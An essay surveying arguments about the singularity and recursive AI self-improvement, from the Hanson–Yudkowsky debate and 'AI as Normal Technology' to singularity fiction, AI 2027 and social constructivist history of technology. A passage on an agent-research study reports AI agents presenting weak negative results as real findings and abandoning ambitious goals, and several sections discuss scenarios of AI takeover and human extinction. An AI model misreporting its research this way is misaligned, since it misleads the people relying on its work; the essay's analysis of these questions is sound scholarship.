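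Chollet later said that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and that it could not do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even translation or customer support. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the remark while discussing whether AI is a normal technology. By then Chollet's claim was about deployment, and it would still be worth checking even if AI systems solved every puzzle he could devise.

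### Progress comes from many contributors

In November and December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovation usually comes from very many small improvements by people in different places, who sell their tools to one another and copy what works. He argued that a project that kept its inventions to itself would have to do without everyone else's.

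Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. This was close to recursive self-improvement, with people making the improvements. Engelbart's laboratory invented the computer mouse and showed what later office software would look like. But other people took up its ideas, and the laboratory never pulled ahead of the rest of the industry.

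Hanson was arguing about where the gains would go, not predicting slow growth. He thought the world economy, which doubles in about 15 years, might double in a month or less once machines could do most human work. People living through that might well call it a singularity. He denied only that one system would leave all the others behind.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that an AI able to redesign its own mind is very different from a firm that buys better tools. He compared humans with chimpanzees. Fairly modest changes to the brain separate the two species, yet humans built a civilization to which chimpanzees contributed nothing, and no trade between the species spread the gains.

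Events since 2008 have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The leading models depend on text from a great many writers and on research that rival companies share. Google's researchers published the transformer, for example, and other companies built products on it. Several companies still have models of roughly similar strength, as Hanson would have expected. But these models are general systems that write software, translate and prove theorems, which looks more like Yudkowsky's single mind than Hanson's market in specialized tools.

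People also disagree about whether many copies of one AI model count as many contributors. When Davidson's co-author presented their paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that running two AI systems in parallel is nothing like hiring two researchers, because each researcher brings different ideas and training. The co-author asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start out identical but could work on different tasks and retrain in different fields. A company that hires real people, by contrast, has to accept weaker candidates as it works through the available talent. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be fine, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots.

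Both expect some benefit from copying, but they disagree about how soon the benefit runs out. Science seems to need people who disagree with one another, and nobody knows how well a company could create that variety by giving its copies different instructions or training. If it could do so cheaply, Hanson's argument would still apply to competition between companies, but we could infer little from it about how fast research could go inside one of them.

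### Effects arrive at the speed of institutions

Even a machine that improved very quickly would have to contend with regulators, contracts and people's settled habits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, made this the center of their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society from outside.

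Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, which people then adopt. In the last stage, diffusion, organizations and laws change to make full use of the products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies these terms to law: building the next language model is invention, making a legal research tool out of it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

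Some of these limits have little to do with how clever the software is. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a self-driving car has to drive in real traffic before its makers can learn from its failures, and how people may not want to be the test subjects. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harms of the delay are obvious.

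Early figures on use fit this account. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, he cites Altman's figures that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users were using ChatGPT's reasoning models on a given day, nearly a year after the models became available. These numbers are from 2025 or earlier, and use has probably grown a lot since. They still show that people can ignore a large improvement in capability even when it is easy to access.

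In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained what this means for self-improvement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count a disappointing new model as evidence for their position or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They wrote that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them. They added that these limits should lie outside the systems, so their argument is partly a recommendation that people keep the limits in place.

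Narayanan and Kapoor also made some testable predictions. They said the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also pointed to a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate," but his predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged.

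Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine or law, but a poor reason to expect slow progress inside AI companies, because they are their own first customers. A company can use its models to build better models without waiting for any law firm or hospital to change. Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, whereas Claude took on a sizable share of Anthropic's AI research within months. Much of AI research is also digital. Physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, but Luuk (2026) points out in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this limit is much weaker in purely digital work.

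The argument could also fail for society at large if AI became capable enough to do the work of diffusion itself, for example by redesigning a hospital's procedures and training its staff, though someone would still have to give it permission.

### Checkable tasks and open questions

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor still thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but their position has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and that they take self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. They still claim that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

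Kapoor and colleagues now criticize both some technologists, who say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics, who reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the skeptics about the trials but object to ending the discussion there, since people could also make drug testing faster. If testing did become faster, society would change sooner than a simple extrapolation from past technologies suggests.

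Their remaining doubts about capability concern open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when its answers can be checked automatically and what it can do when they can't. Kirgis and colleagues, a team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

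The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had chosen. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of these failures. This gives some support to the worry about groupthink, since models from rival companies had similar weaknesses.

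Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The study is still good evidence about what AI agents could do in the summer of 2026, because the failures were specific and the reviewers knew the questions very well. It is weaker evidence against runaway self-improvement. Patel argues that AI companies can make a great deal of progress on improvements they can check, and the agents in this study had no trouble with the engineering.

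Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, thinks progress of that kind will not be enough. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics and that some systems now improve parts of their own learning machinery. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own software in ways that can improve its later rewrites. This goes beyond what El Louadi saw in November 2025, when he wrote that every self-improvement experiment had leveled off after a cycle or two. But Klainerman says such systems "do not come close" to self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

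His main reason is that current systems get better at meeting goals people have set for them, such as predicting the next word or making code run faster. He asks what goal of this sort would have led a machine to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He also compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life in a laboratory. After seventy years, biologists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another.

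The comparison is useful but imperfect, because biologists don't yet have a working cell, whereas AI companies already have a working loop and are trying to remove people from it one task at a time. Klainerman's question about goals is harder to answer. For the foreseeable future, he expects people to come up with the new ideas that major advances in AI require. But if most progress in AI comes from persistence and new combinations of known ideas, as Patel believes, machines could advance the field considerably without inventing anything comparable to calculus. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models, so the skeptical claim it addresses should become easier to judge.

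## The singularity as a tool for imagining the future

Some people who write about the singularity would still use the idea even if they knew the singularity would never happen. They use it to work out what they value, to plan for futures they can't predict, or to describe the world they already live in. Paweł Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, sums up this view in a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, calling the singularity "ultimately a tool for thinking about other things." An idea can be useful in this way without being true, but it can also mislead the people who use it.

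### A novelist's problem

Vinge believed that the singularity was coming, but he first encountered it as a problem in writing science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do. In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that they had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future." The more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they reached something they couldn't know.

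Vinge explains the wall in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but no one could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people would be to a superhuman mind roughly what the goldfish is to us, so a novelist can't write convincing dialogue for such a mind.

Leaving superhuman minds out of a story doesn't solve the problem. In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said that science-fiction writers were the first occupational group the singularity affected, "whether or not the Singularity actually happens," because many of their readers expected it and wouldn't believe in a realistic future without it. His best-known solution was to set novels in a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is physically impossible in some regions, which he admits is a "magical assumption." This setting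 also shows how much ordinary space adventure depends on having no characters far cleverer than the reader.

### Two ways past the wall

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) imagines life after a possible singularity without depicting the event itself. Its characters can seal themselves in a "bobble," a sphere inside which time stops until a set date. Those whose bobbles burst after a certain point in the twenty-third century find an empty Earth. Humanity may have passed through a singularity, or aliens may have killed everyone, and the clues fit both explanations. One couple, the Korolevs, spend fifty million years collecting survivors so that they can restart civilization and have a singularity of their own. Then somebody strands Marta Korolev outside the bobbles, where she dies alone, and a detective considers both her murder and humanity's disappearance. He solves the murder, but the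 novel only hints at what happened to everyone else.

Since Vinge can't describe life after the singularity, he describes the approach to it. The survivors left at different dates, and even those who left only slightly later have better technology. The last to leave have private arsenals larger than those of twentieth-century countries. Readers can see the acceleration by comparing the characters, and Vinge never has to invent a superhuman one. The Korolevs' plan also raises a question about values. They could settle for a quiet human life on a recovered planet, but they want a singularity, even though one may have emptied the planet.

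Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the singularity, in parts called "Slow Takeoff," "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity." Stross told Locus that the book grew out of a single story, "Lobsters." Early on, the first of the family helps some uploaded lobster brains escape human interference, which sets a legal precedent for the rights of artificial minds. By the last part, the machines' descendants have taken apart the inner planets to build an enormous solar-powered computer. They run an economy in which no human can compete, and the family watches from floating cities on Saturn. Vinge called the book probably "the most courageous walkthrough" of the singularity. He also recalled Stross saying that, by the time the story reached the 2070s, he no longer seriously claimed that the real singularity would be like his description.

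*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a forum post, uses the novel to test some people's expectation that many AI systems will hold one another in check while something like a normal economy carries on. The writer thinks this unlikely, but wanted somebody to work it through in detail and realized that Stross more or less had. Stross himself, commenting online as cstross, warns readers never to call the book optimistic, because by the end the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations.

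Stross gets rid of humanity through competition that people can no longer win, in a future that mostly keeps to gradual change with no single machine taking over the world. He chose the ending, so it isn't evidence that anything of the kind would happen. But anyone who assumes that people would be all right under those conditions now has to explain what would go differently.

The freedom to choose an ending is also a weakness. Frelik argues that once writers accept that no one can see past the singularity, any vision of what follows is as good as any other, so singularity fiction includes both the most and the least disciplined reasoning in the genre. In an article excerpted by Canavan (2008), Stross also criticizes the undisciplined work, complaining that many writers misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything."

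Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* adds that novelists and screenwriters usually skip over how machine intelligence comes about. In Vinge's *True Names*, a rogue intelligence grows from a scrap of abandoned government code, which he explains in a few paragraphs at the end. In *The Terminator*, the military computer simply "got smart." The article's account of AI as a set of specialized programs with no trend toward generality is badly out of date, but its complaint about the stories is fair. They can help readers imagine living alongside superior machines, but they offer almost no information about whether anyone could build such machines, or how quickly.

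### Testing values and assumptions

An extreme case can bring out a conflict between things people want. In the *Lightspeed* interview, Vinge considers the wish to live forever. He is all for a life of a thousand years, but he suspects that by 100,000 years a human mind would have used up its capacity for anything new and become "a repeating tape loop." To avoid this, a person would have to keep growing intellectually, which a singularity might allow. But they might end up with no more in common with their original self than an adult has with the fertilized egg they grew from. Anyone who wants both to live forever and to remain the same person may have to choose, and can learn which they care about more by imagining such a life.

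Imagined futures also reveal assumptions, sometimes only to later readers. *The Singularity Isn't Simple!* (2018), an essay from a computing department in Wales, gives the example of Michael Moorcock's trilogy *Dancers at the End of Time*, published in full in 1976. Its characters live millions of years from now and can do almost anything. But to find out what is happening on the other side of the planet, they create a plane or a flying train and go to look, because Moorcock hadn't thought of anything like the internet.

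The same essay questions whether the singularity would be a break in history, as the word suggests. If it happened overnight, most people would probably still wake up the next morning. A future that nobody can predict may follow quite continuously from the present. *Accelerando* is useful partly because its characters go on having divorces, debts and elections while the solar system changes around them.

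Stories also bring more people into the discussion. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, argues that accurate information isn't enough to get the public to engage with something as technical and distant as advanced AI. People also need "evocative stories" that catch their attention and make the subject accessible. But Goode acknowledges that mainstream films have taught audiences to think of machines as either servants or masters, and that these films are more often about what makes humans special than about who will own the machines.

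### Planning for a singularity that never comes

Planners use imagined futures to prepare for what might happen. To help computing specialists resist bad futurology, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, advised them never to rely on a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated," or on a single grand projection. Instead, they should work out several credible scenarios, decide what the early symptoms of each would be, and watch for them, so that they could take advantage of a good future or perhaps prevent a bad one. Vinge admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

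Vinge built three of his four scenarios by asking what can happen to exponential growth in computer hardware. It can collapse, for instance after an electromagnetic attack on the chips that everything depends on. It can level off, leaving programmers to patch old software forever. Or it can continue long enough to produce a singularity. In the fourth scenario, computers enforce the law everywhere. His advice about trends raises doubts about his 1993 forecast, which relied heavily on a trend.

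Vinge (2007) gives the fullest example of the method in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for a series on long-term thinking. If the singularity is coming, nobody can usefully plan beyond it, so he would have had nothing to say to an audience that wanted to think in millennia. He therefore assumed that his forecast would fail, and tried to work out why it might and what would follow.

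His explanation is that nobody ever learns to write the software. Programming remains a branch of engineering, while projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might send a dozen planes to the same point in the sky. Customers stop buying faster chips that no one can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching any physical limit. Research that depends on better computers then stalls too. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes asking where the singularity was.

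He then took three paths forward from there, covering tens of thousands of years:

- In "A Return to MADness," environmental stress pushes nations back to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, known as mutually assured destruction. One "bad afternoon" sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and humanity slowly dies out.
- In "The Golden Age," the population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people live long, healthy lives. Those who expect to be around in 500 years have good reason to think that far ahead.
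- In "The Wheel of Time," civilization falls and recovers over and over. Its heroes are archaeologists and people who dig useful programs out of the ruins.

Vinge thought the last of these the most probable. His main practical conclusion was that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet, and should build self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. Since launch costs had hardly changed since about 1980, he wanted his audience to reject any large human spaceflight program that didn't first make reaching orbit at least ten times cheaper. He also recommended research on extending human life, which he thought would help in most of the scenarios.

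The explanation for the failure has not held up well, since AI systems now write software capably. But because Vinge described in advance what the failure would look like, we can see that it hasn't happened. His worries about nuclear war never depended on the software, and they are as reasonable as they were in 2007. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) still called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, on the schedule he had given in 1993. He used the idea as both a forecast and a planning device, and planning for its failure made him a more careful forecaster.

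### One story with dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes the near future month by month, following a fictional American AI company whose systems take over more and more of its research. Late in the story, it splits into two endings. In one, a race with China continues and the AI systems wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and humans stay in charge, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

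Its authors offered it as both an exercise and a forecast. Writing a complete story forced them to deal with questions that a general argument can skip, such as who in the government finds out, and when. They said they were aiming for accuracy and were not recommending either ending. A later section examines how accurate it has been.

The detail makes *AI 2027* much easier to test than Vinge's talk, but it also makes the story seem likelier than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance of happening. Yet a vivid account of all ten can feel more convincing than a bare statement of the first. Vinge's rule against single projections would help. *AI 2027* has two endings, which is better than one, but they share most of their plot, and neither covers the possibility that self-improvement fades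 out. The authors did invite rival scenarios and offered prizes for them.

Readers who accept the main argument can still disagree about the rest. In *Singularity Scenarios*, the futurist Cascio (2009) joked that he differed from singularity enthusiasts on "two small issues: what comes before a Singularity, and what comes after."

### Stories about the present

Critics often read science fiction as a comment on its own time. Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot," is about a machine uprising, but its first audiences had recently lived through revolutions and could recognize the politics of industrial labor in it. Several writers have read the singularity the same way.

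The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a short 2010 essay, "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone," that the singularity has already happened. He identified it as the industrial revolution, which he said was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew explosively and unpredictably, human life changed beyond recognition, and markets and bureaucracies, vast inhuman systems for processing information, took control of people's lives.

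Shalizi's comparison makes a familiar period look strange and reminds readers that people have lived through something like a singularity before. It fits accelerating change well and Vinge's horizon fairly well, since nobody in 1750 could have described 1918. It fits Good's loop less well, because although factories helped to build better factories, people still did the inventing. Vinge would say that without superhuman minds the period wasn't a singularity. Shalizi could answer that a market already handles more information than any human mind can. Even if he is right, a past singularity doesn't rule out another.

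The critic Steven Shaviro, in his 2009 essay "The Singularity Is Here," reads Stross's novel *Accelerando* as a picture of finance capital, money that makes more money with less and less need for human beings. In the novel, travelers meet an alien that is also a corporation and resembles a pyramid scheme, and bailiffs come to repossess the heroine. Stross has described the book in similar terms, as a story in which competition goes so far that mere humans become something to eat, like the dodo. Shaviro's reading of the novel is a good one, but it can't show whether real machines will improve themselves. It suggests why that idea feels plausible to people who already live with an economy they can't follow or control.

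The most common reading of this kind is religious. In "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writers about the end of the world. Both groups feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and believe people will receive better bodies to enjoy it in. The comparison can also be favorable. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* called Vinge's idea "a worthy contribution" to a long tradition of thinking about how humans might transcend themselves.

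Thelot (2026) takes the comparison further in *The AI Apocalypse*, dividing end-of-the-world stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophet's warning, a time of suffering, the near destruction of humanity, an intervention, and paradise. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are the flawed starting point, lost jobs are the suffering, superintelligence is the danger, and the researcher who learns to control it is the savior. Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties."

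That conclusion doesn't follow, because the shape of a story isn't evidence about whether its events will happen. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists deflecting an asteroid at the last second. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. They would give a warning, people would panic, and engineers would try to save everyone. The story would fit most of the template, but ignoring the astronomers would still be a terrible idea. Whether the asteroid hits depends on its orbit, just as whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on factors such as how quickly improvements get harder to find.

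The singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy still gives believers a reason to check their arguments more carefully, because people who long for paradise, or who enjoy being among the few who know the truth, may accept weak arguments for it. Thelot also asks who would benefit from the promised paradise, given that most of its leading prophets are wealthy Western men, which is a good question whether or not the prophecy is true.

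In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) makes a stronger criticism, comparing belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to belief in a conspiracy. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. Heaven argues that nothing can refute the idea because nobody defines it precisely and its predicted arrival date keeps moving. This criticism of how people handle evidence applies to many statements about the singularity, including some of the executives' announcements in 2026. It applies much less to a claim with a date and a definition, which can turn out to be wrong.

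### From "if" to "then"

A careful writer can still mislead people with an imagined future. In "If and Then," a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how. An author first says that if some technology arrived, we would face a certain problem, then treats the problem as one people must deal with now, without showing that the technology is likely. In one of Nordmann's examples, if medicine could stop aging, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Soon anyone who doubts that such research will succeed is accused of complicity in murder. Nordmann thought that people have limited moral attention, and that imaginary futures were drawing it away from technologies already in use.

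Writing about the singularity contains clear cases of this. Good reasoned carefully about what would follow *if* people built an ultraintelligent machine, but he had already declared that human survival depended on building one early. In 1993, Vinge wrote that if the singularity "can happen, it will." He argued that competition would outweigh fear of the result, because any country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. His argument may be a good one, but it goes from "possible" to "inevitable" in a single step, leaving little room for treaties or for people changing their minds. Chalmers avoided the same jump by attaching "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument.

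Still, Nordmann's objection doesn't justify ignoring everything uncertain. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. When a possible harm is very large and preparing for it takes years, even a modest probability can justify acting now. But someone has to estimate that probability and give the evidence for it. Hardly anyone could do that for self-improving machines in 2007. It is more feasible now that AI companies use their models to build the next ones and outsiders can measure some of the results. Nordmann's objection is therefore weaker than it was against claims about AI research over the next few years, but not against arguments that start from digital immortality or the colonization of the galaxy.

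### What makes an imagined future useful

Whether an imagined future comes true can't be the test, because nobody knows in time. As *The Singularity Isn’t Simple!* observes, people can judge the reasons for a prediction when somebody makes it, but its accuracy only later, when the reasons no longer matter much. Vinge's rules and Nordmann's objection suggest four questions that anyone can ask in advance:

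1. Does the author keep the "if" in view, and give reasons to think it likely?
2. Are there serious alternatives, including one in which the main idea fails?
3. Does the author name signs that would be likely in this future and unlikely in the others?
4. Does it help someone make a decision now, or see more clearly what they value?

Vinge's 2007 talk does well on all four, even though its main assumption about software now looks wrong. His 1993 paper does worse on signs. It lists several people should notice as the singularity approaches, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and the ever faster spread of new ideas. But anyone who expects gradual progress would predict the same things, so they don't help tell the two futures apart.

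The strong horizon claim is the least useful version of the singularity for planning, since nobody can prepare for a world they can know nothing about. Even Vinge didn't stick to it. At the 2007 talk he said that intelligent machines would probably be wise enough to keep humans as a backup. Asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to spare them, he replied, "About four hours." He was presumably joking, and nobody has evidence for a better estimate.

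Kurzweil's smooth curves have the opposite fault. They date every development but describe only one future, so a planner who relies on them has no alternative if progress departs from the curve.

Good's loop is the most useful for planning, because it consists of steps that can fail separately. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to be true for the process to take off, and Thorstad's fishing pond is a serious alternative in which it doesn't. Observers could also tell the two apart. In a runaway, each round of improvement would bring a larger gain or take less time than the one before, even without more researchers or chips. In Thorstad's alternative, the gains would shrink or the rounds would slow down unless a company kept adding both. A government could decide now what it would do if it saw the runaway pattern.

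Nobody has comparable signs to look for in the world after such a runaway. The novels *Marooned in Realtime* and *Accelerando* are about as useful as any forecast of that world, provided that readers use them to consider what future they would want rather than as predictions.

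## The case that technology is always made by people

The sentence "AI improves itself" has a machine as its subject and no people in it. Many historians and sociologists of technology distrust sentences like this. Their objection combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- The *causal claim* is that no machine exists without people who fund it, build it, label its data, power it and repair it.
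- The *explanatory claim* is that the choices and conflicts of social groups explain why a technology takes the form it does, and that no inner logic of technology does.
- The *moral claim* is that saying "technology will do this" hides who is responsible.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A general may believe that missiles were bound to become more accurate and still know every contractor who built them. Someone who thinks advanced AI was inevitable can still blame a company for releasing a dangerous model.

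### The people behind a model

The causal claim is plainly true of current AI. Investors pay for the chips, construction crews build the data centers, and electricians keep them running. Models learn from text that many people wrote for other purposes. *From Enclosure to Foreclosure and Beyond* points to research on some of the least visible contributions, including the materials in the hardware and the work of gathering and labeling data. Some of these researchers compare AI companies to colonial powers that take personal data instead of land.

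People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Acceleration can be self-sustaining and still depend on outside inputs, as long as it doesn't need them to grow. A laboratory with the same staff, chips and electricity supply every year could, in principle, make each advance in less time than the last. So we can infer little from the causal claim about how fast AI will improve. The claim is more useful for finding where people could interrupt the process, for example by withholding money, chips or power.

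### Two kinds of determinism

The explanatory claim is more contentious because it contradicts at least half of technological determinism. In their *Introductory essay* to a book on the social shaping of technology, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) divide determinism into a theory of society and a theory of technology.

As a theory of society, determinism holds that new machines cause social change. The historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup brought about feudalism. Stirrups let riders fight without falling off, but mounted warriors needed costly horses, armor and training, so society had to reorganize to support them. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England, so other conditions must have mattered too. They still think this half of determinism is partly true, because technology does affect how people live together.

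Determinism is partly the theory that machines change by following science or a logic of their own. MacKenzie and Wajcman firmly reject this part and worry about its political effects, because people who believe it tend to ask how to adapt to the next machine and forget to ask whether they want it or what it should be like.

Kurzweil's smooth curves fit this theory closely, since they project dates for future machines without accounting for who will decide to build them. Good's loop doesn't depend on the theory, because it describes what machines could do if people built them and let them work. Chalmers explicitly allowed that people might choose not to.

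A belief can make people passive and still be true, however, so the case against determinism has to come from history.

### How the bicycle got its tires

The best-known historical case is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out an approach they called the social construction of technology. They borrowed it from sociologists of science, who try to explain accepted and rejected theories in the same way, without assuming that the accepted ones were accepted because they were true. A historian of technology therefore can't just say that the better design succeeded, because people at the time disagreed about what "better" meant.

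The standard bicycle around 1880 was the high-wheeled "Ordinary," later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Traditional histories draw a line from it to the modern bicycle and treat other designs as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker show that these designs were serious rivals at the time. Manufacturers sold some of the supposed mistakes, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks in hindsight like an important step forward, failed commercially.

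Pinch and Bijker then ask which groups cared about the bicycle and what it meant to each, because a design feature becomes a problem only when some group sees it as one. Sporting cyclists liked the high wheel. Women were not supposed to ride it, and in 1885 a magazine told a young reader that cycling wasn't sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some opponents threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels.

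The air-filled tire shows how such arguments end. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tire was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it because it looked like a sausage. When air tires first appeared on a racing bicycle, spectators laughed again, until the bicycle beat all its rivals. Soon no serious racer used anything else. Racers and the public had accepted the tire as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker point out that this outcome wasn't logically necessary. People could have decided that speed wasn't the most important quality in a bicycle, or that a racetrack was a poor test of performance on ordinary roads.

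The study explains the choice of goal more convincingly than the result. Social groups decided that speed mattered and that races would measure it, but whether air tires were faster depended on the physics of rubber and air.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that strengthens whatever kinds of output lead to answers a computer can mark as correct. People chose to reward these answers, partly because checking them takes little effort, and models became very good at producing them. With other priorities, companies might have built systems with different strengths, though wanting a machine to be good at something doesn't guarantee that anyone can build it.

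### Steering a missile

Missile accuracy is a harder case for the explanatory claim, because it improved so steadily after 1945 that it seemed to follow a law. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance based on many interviews with people involved, argues that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable.

The physicist Dietrich Schroeer (1994) summarizes the evidence in a review of the book. The US Air Force wanted accurate missiles to hit military targets. The Navy planned to aim its submarine missiles at targets such as cities, which didn't require much precision, and it opposed greater accuracy. Engineers promoted rival ways of steering missiles, including radio, the stars and onboard instruments. The choice between them often depended more on forceful personalities than on technical comparisons. One such personality was Charles Stark Draper, whose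 laboratory at MIT had a guidance system ready for the MX missile before anyone had chosen the missile for development.

In MacKenzie's account, missile accuracy rose smoothly because institutions expected it to and organized their work accordingly. He thinks outsiders miss this because the politics of nuclear weapons resembles office politics, which he describes as "intricate, devious, and boring." Such politics is much harder to remember than a story about unstoppable technology.

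Schroeer agrees that greater accuracy wasn't inevitable, but he thinks the opportunity to achieve it, by whatever method, put people under tremendous pressure to take it. The Navy resisted but still ended up with better guidance, because its missiles' range kept growing and they needed it to stay as accurate as before. This is a good objection, because a goal that engineers can reach by five different routes may be harder to avoid.

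The same disagreement came up in 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that inventions become inevitable once their components exist. They pointed out that different people had often made the same invention independently. Patel's point that the transformer combined known ideas is similar.

MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that apparently identical inventions often turn out to be different, and that people can start from the same technology and go in different directions. American and Soviet engineers both began with the German V-2 rocket and built significantly different missiles. The German company I. G. Farben learned to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, then gasoline from coal, each time by combining chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure. The German state wanted fuel that didn't depend on imports in wartime. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps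 but not the third, though the third looked like a natural continuation.

These cases best support the explanatory claim where groups wanted different things. The claim is weaker where powerful groups all want the same thing. Several AI companies, for example, now want systems that can do AI research, and competition also leaves each of them less room to choose otherwise.

### One thing called AI

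Some critics object to the word "AI" itself. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, the anthropologist Suchman (2023) asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even as they argue about it. She writes that treating it this way encourages investment, and that controversy can too. Someone who says AI will cure cancer and someone who says it will destroy civilization both assume that one powerful thing called AI is about to act, so critics may strengthen the idea they want to weaken. Suchman would rather ask where particular techniques are used, whose interests they serve and what effects they have.

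The linguist Bender (2026) notes that people use the word for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text.

This criticism fits the newest systems less well, because a single model can now do many jobs. But the claim that "AI improved itself" is still vague. It could mean that a program rewrote its own tools, that a model wrote code for training its successor, or that a company used a model's earnings to hire more engineers. These events have very different implications for an intelligence explosion.

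In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, Weyl and Lanier (2020) respond to the fear, common at the time, that China would win an AI race because it could collect data freely and direct resources centrally. They argue that this fear rests on an ideology whose goal is to replace human judgment with machines. They object to that goal, calling such replacement "a mirage", and compare the ideology to central planning, in which a small technical elite designs systems that decide for everyone else.

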